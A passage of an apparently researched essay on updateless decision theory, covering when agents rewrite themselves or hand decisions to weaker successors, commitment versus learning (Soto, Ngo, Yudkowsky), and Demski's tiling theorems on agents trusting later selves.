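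An agent that can rewrite itself before the toss will become one that refuses. But if it can first rewrite itself only after the coin has landed tails, it will take the $10 and then become an agent that refuses in later games, because heads is no longer in its future and the agent has no reason to protect that outcome. *Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents* says that powerful agents would become something like updateless, "but only for future decisions".

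The same can happen with calculations. If a parent already treats the forecast as fixed when it rewrites itself, it may create a son that one-boxes only against future predictors, as the causal parent discussed earlier does. Nesov thought it even less clear how self-modification could handle uncertainty about computations than uncertainty about observations.

Nesov concluded that preserving an agent's values isn't enough, because those values must first cover possibilities that the agent's evidence has ruled out. Nesov would give every version of an agent the same fixed definition of values, but let the versions use different decision procedures and cooperate as unrelated agents would. A parent and a weak successor could be two such versions. But Dai asked how anyone knows that unrelated agents can cooperate so generally, and Nesov admitted to being "utterly confused" about how to define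 such values.

### Whether either side would undo the handover

A handover can come undone from either end. The parent may take the decision back, or the successor may stop being weak.

A parent that is updateless only about observations will overrule the successor if it learns that the box is full and can still intervene. A logically updateless parent won't, but it also wouldn't take the second box if it made the choice itself. So without an external lock, most parents that would leave a successor alone had no need to hand over the decision.

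Handing the decision to a simple successor isn't enough to help a restrained parent that is too complicated for a slow predictor to understand. The predictor could read a ten-line successor, but it would also have to know that the parent won't take the decision back, which requires understanding the parent. This problem would be solved by a lock that keeps the parent from taking the decision back and that the predictor can check, or by a handover that ends the parent.

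It is less obvious that the successor would keep to the arrangement. Suppose a successor is limited to 10^90 steps and, before it chooses a box, someone offers it enough hardware for 10^200. If it is an updateless agent in the original form, it would use the hardware, work out the predictor's forecast and take both boxes, as its parent would have done.

A successor that also weighs the disadvantages of thinking longer, as in UDT2, could refuse the offer. With the earlier estimates, deciding now is worth $950,000. If the extra computation would lead it to two-box, and the predictor could foresee this, accepting is worth $51,000 in this problem. The successor should therefore refuse unless the hardware is worth more than $899,000 to it elsewhere. If the offer remains open, it can choose its box first and upgrade afterwards.

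Once the successor has the money, it has no reason to stay weak unless it expects another predictor. Upgrading itself would reduce the later losses described in the previous section. But it would then be as capable as its parent was, and might have to hand over the decision again when the next predictor came.

Demski considered a similar question about policy selection, asking whether a policy chosen for a whole series of decisions would ever replace itself with another. Demski set aside replacements that only make the code more efficient and cases in which a predictor gives a large reward for self-modification.

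In the remaining cases, Demski suggested, a policy could imitate a better one instead of becoming it. Suppose policy A finds that policy B, which runs about as fast, would do better from now on. A can use the logical inductor's beliefs about what B would do to imitate it. Demski thought some result of this kind was probably provable, but that the proof would need to limit how much computing time a policy may use.

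Imitation may not be enough in the cases that Demski set aside. Dai's program K cooperates only if the other player has also become K, so it won't cooperate with a player that just works out what K would do and makes the same move. A slow predictor might be able to read policy B but not the calculations that A uses to imitate it. In both cases the agent gains by actually being the other program, which was the original reason for considering a handover.

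Demski also worried that a policy might remain unchanged for the wrong reason. "The policy is locked-in," Demski wrote, and nothing guarantees that it will incorporate anything from better ones. Demski would have preferred an agent that could keep thinking about which policy to use and stay reflectively consistent, but didn't expect policy selection to produce one.

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) gives a puzzle that shows how keeping to a locked-in policy can become uncomfortable. An agent pays in a counterfactual mugging. A week later the predictor returns and asks for money again over the same coin toss. The agent's prior still gives the coin a 50% chance of having landed the other way, so it pays again. At the earlier stakes, a year of weekly visits would lose the agent $520, although under its prior the policy of paying had an expected value of 52 × $45 = $2,340.

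LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* describes an agent that can change some of the probabilities it uses to judge policies without fully updating on its evidence. Such a successor might revise a commitment after learning that it rested on badly mistaken early beliefs, yet still one-box after learning the forecast. It would need some way to tell these two kinds of information apart.

### How much to learn before committing

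In 2024 Martín Soto, who had worked with Demski on logically updateless agents, argued that no general rule can do this. An agent that lets its action depend on a piece of information can respond to it well, but others may exploit the dependence. If the agent commits without the information, it avoids exploitation but may commit to something foolish.

An agent can't solve this problem by learning everything first and then deciding which information to use. That decision would depend on everything the agent had learned, so the agent would lose the advantage of committing early. If the decision didn't depend on the new information, the agent would be relying on its early beliefs again.

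Soto allows that an agent could escape the problem if it knew its future well enough. Suppose the only use for some digit of π is to answer a question on a television quiz. The agent could commit to calculating the digit if the host asks and then forgetting it, so that in every other situation it could still act as if it didn't know the digit. But agents usually don't know which situations they will face or which facts will be useful in them.

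In a comment on Demski's post, Richard Ngo proposed the extra stage described earlier, in which an even weaker state of the market decides how the early stage should choose. Demski replied that it seemed better in principle to respect human intuitions about when to be updateless. An AI system that was too updateless could give up control to beings that we don't think exist, while one that updated too readily could miss the chance to cooperate with similar agents elsewhere in a multiverse.

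Soto told Ngo that more stages can help in particular cases, and that the work with Demski had used some. Each added stage protects the agent further against harmful information, but leaves the first choice to a stage that knows even less. Adding stages therefore doesn't remove the trade-off between choosing too early, before learning enough, and too late, after learning too much. An agent could avoid both only if it already knew what it wanted to learn, which would take a lot of thought, or if it happened to start with the right beliefs. Soto therefore thought researchers should look for what works in the situations agents actually face, since no solution would work for all of them.

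In reply to Soto's 2024 argument, Yudkowsky said that an updateless agent never needs to remain ignorant, because it can learn anything and then respond as its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed but added that the past self still has to decide how the agent should respond, and that agents with different early beliefs will decide differently. If Yudkowsky is right, an ideal agent does not need a weaker successor. Soto's answer explains why a real agent might still be unable to find the right response in advance.

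Another commenter preferred to keep updateless theory in its original form, because an agent that follows it never has a reason to avoid thinking. If the agent expected many problems like counterfactual mugging with a logical coin, it could precommit in some other way, for example by making another agent. Soto objected that the agent would have to precommit before it had thought much, so it might make a bad precommitment. The commenter was willing to accept some losses in return for a simpler theory.

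An agent can do better if it knows how a particular predictor works. *Doubts about Updatelessness* considers a predictor that pays $2 if a bit is 1, provided the agent would have paid $1 had the bit been 0. The agent can first look at another bit, which matches the main one 75% of the time.

An agent that always pays when asked averages 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50. An agent that looks at the second bit and is willing to pay only if it is 1 averages 0.5 × (0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1) = $0.625. But this works only if the predictor keeps the second bit the same when it imagines the main bit being 0. If the predictor also imagines a different second bit, the agent should choose its policy before looking. *Doubts about Updatelessness* concludes that an agent should learn everything the predictor will hold fixed and then choose a policy.

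Demski and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a coin of unknown bias, where every bias is equally likely. The agent sees some practice tosses before the one that counts. After ten heads in a row, it should give heads a probability of 11/12. A policy of paying $10 on heads for a possible $100 on tails is then worth about −$0.83, so the agent should refuse to pay if the predictor considers only what the agent would do after those ten heads. If the predictor averages over everything the agent might have seen, the agent should treat the coin as fair and pay.

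In Newcomb's problem, the rules and the amounts of money stay fixed while the forecast varies with the agent's choice, so the agent can safely use everything except the forecast. This rule is clear when the agent already understands the predictor, but it doesn't refute Soto, whose agent has to commit before it knows which predictors it will meet. The agent also has to think to find out what a predictor holds fixed, and it may learn the forecast while doing so.

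Soto prefers a version of policy selection in which the early stage keeps learning, but much more slowly than the later one. If the early stage selects a policy of paying in counterfactual mugging, the agent will pay for a long time, although the early stage may eventually reverse that choice. The commitment doesn't need the fixed expiry date that some earlier proposals used, but the agent would not pay a predictor that came after the reversal.

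### Proofs that an agent would leave itself alone

Demski has continued to look for conditions under which an agent would approve of its later self. Demski's *Seeking Collaborators* (2024) says that a set of properties "tiles" if an agent and its successor both have them and this guarantees that no self-modification will remove them.

The theorem about complete tables is too easy because the agent makes only one decision and never has to trust a later one. Demski and colleagues therefore also studied agents that choose a separate action for each observation, without knowing what they will choose elsewhere. Like UDT1 in the earlier puzzle about copies, such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice, and someone erases its memory of the first press before the second. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice and nothing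 otherwise. If it thinks the probability that its other press is red is above 2/3, it expects more money from pressing red, and it would benefit from a modification that made it press green both times.

Their theorem assumes that such failures don't occur. It also covers only modifications that each change the response to a single observation. Under these and some further assumptions, the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, even though it can't predict its later actions.

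The most demanding assumption is that the agent can judge how much its best later choice will be worth without knowing what that choice is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. They concede that this is close to assuming away the uncertainty they wanted to allow.

Later work has relaxed some of the assumptions. According to *Understanding Trust Project Update* (Demski, 2026), the follow-up paper *Communication & Trust* (2025) treats every action as having some chance of disrupting the agent's computation, whereas the first paper treated self-modification as a separate type of action that always works. *Tiling Without Omniscience* replaces the chess-move assumption with errors that average out to zero as the agent learns. In his latest project, described in his MATS mentor profile, *Abram Demski*, Demski studies when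 one logical inductor should trust another if both update on what they learn.

These results don't yet settle whether an agent would hand its decision to a weaker successor. *Understanding Trust* and *Tiling Without Omniscience* assume that modifying oneself to take an action has the same value as later taking that action without the modification. A slow predictor can make these values differ, because it may understand an early handover but not a later choice.

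A critic raised a similar point with Demski, that an early decision to bind oneself may be correlated with different agents' decisions than a later decision to act. For example, a human's decision whether to program an AI system to take some action may be correlated mostly with other humans' decisions, while the AI system's own decision a thousand years later may be correlated mostly with those of other AI systems. Binding oneself now could then be better or worse than waiting, even if the final action is the same.

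Demski agreed that this was a big assumption, but replied that every such theorem needs assumptions and that the useful question is when agents tile. Demski would count it as a success if an updateless agent replaced itself where the assumptions failed, but chose its successor sensibly. By that standard, a parent that hands the choice of boxes to a one-boxer in time hasn't necessarily failed, even though it isn't reflectively stable.
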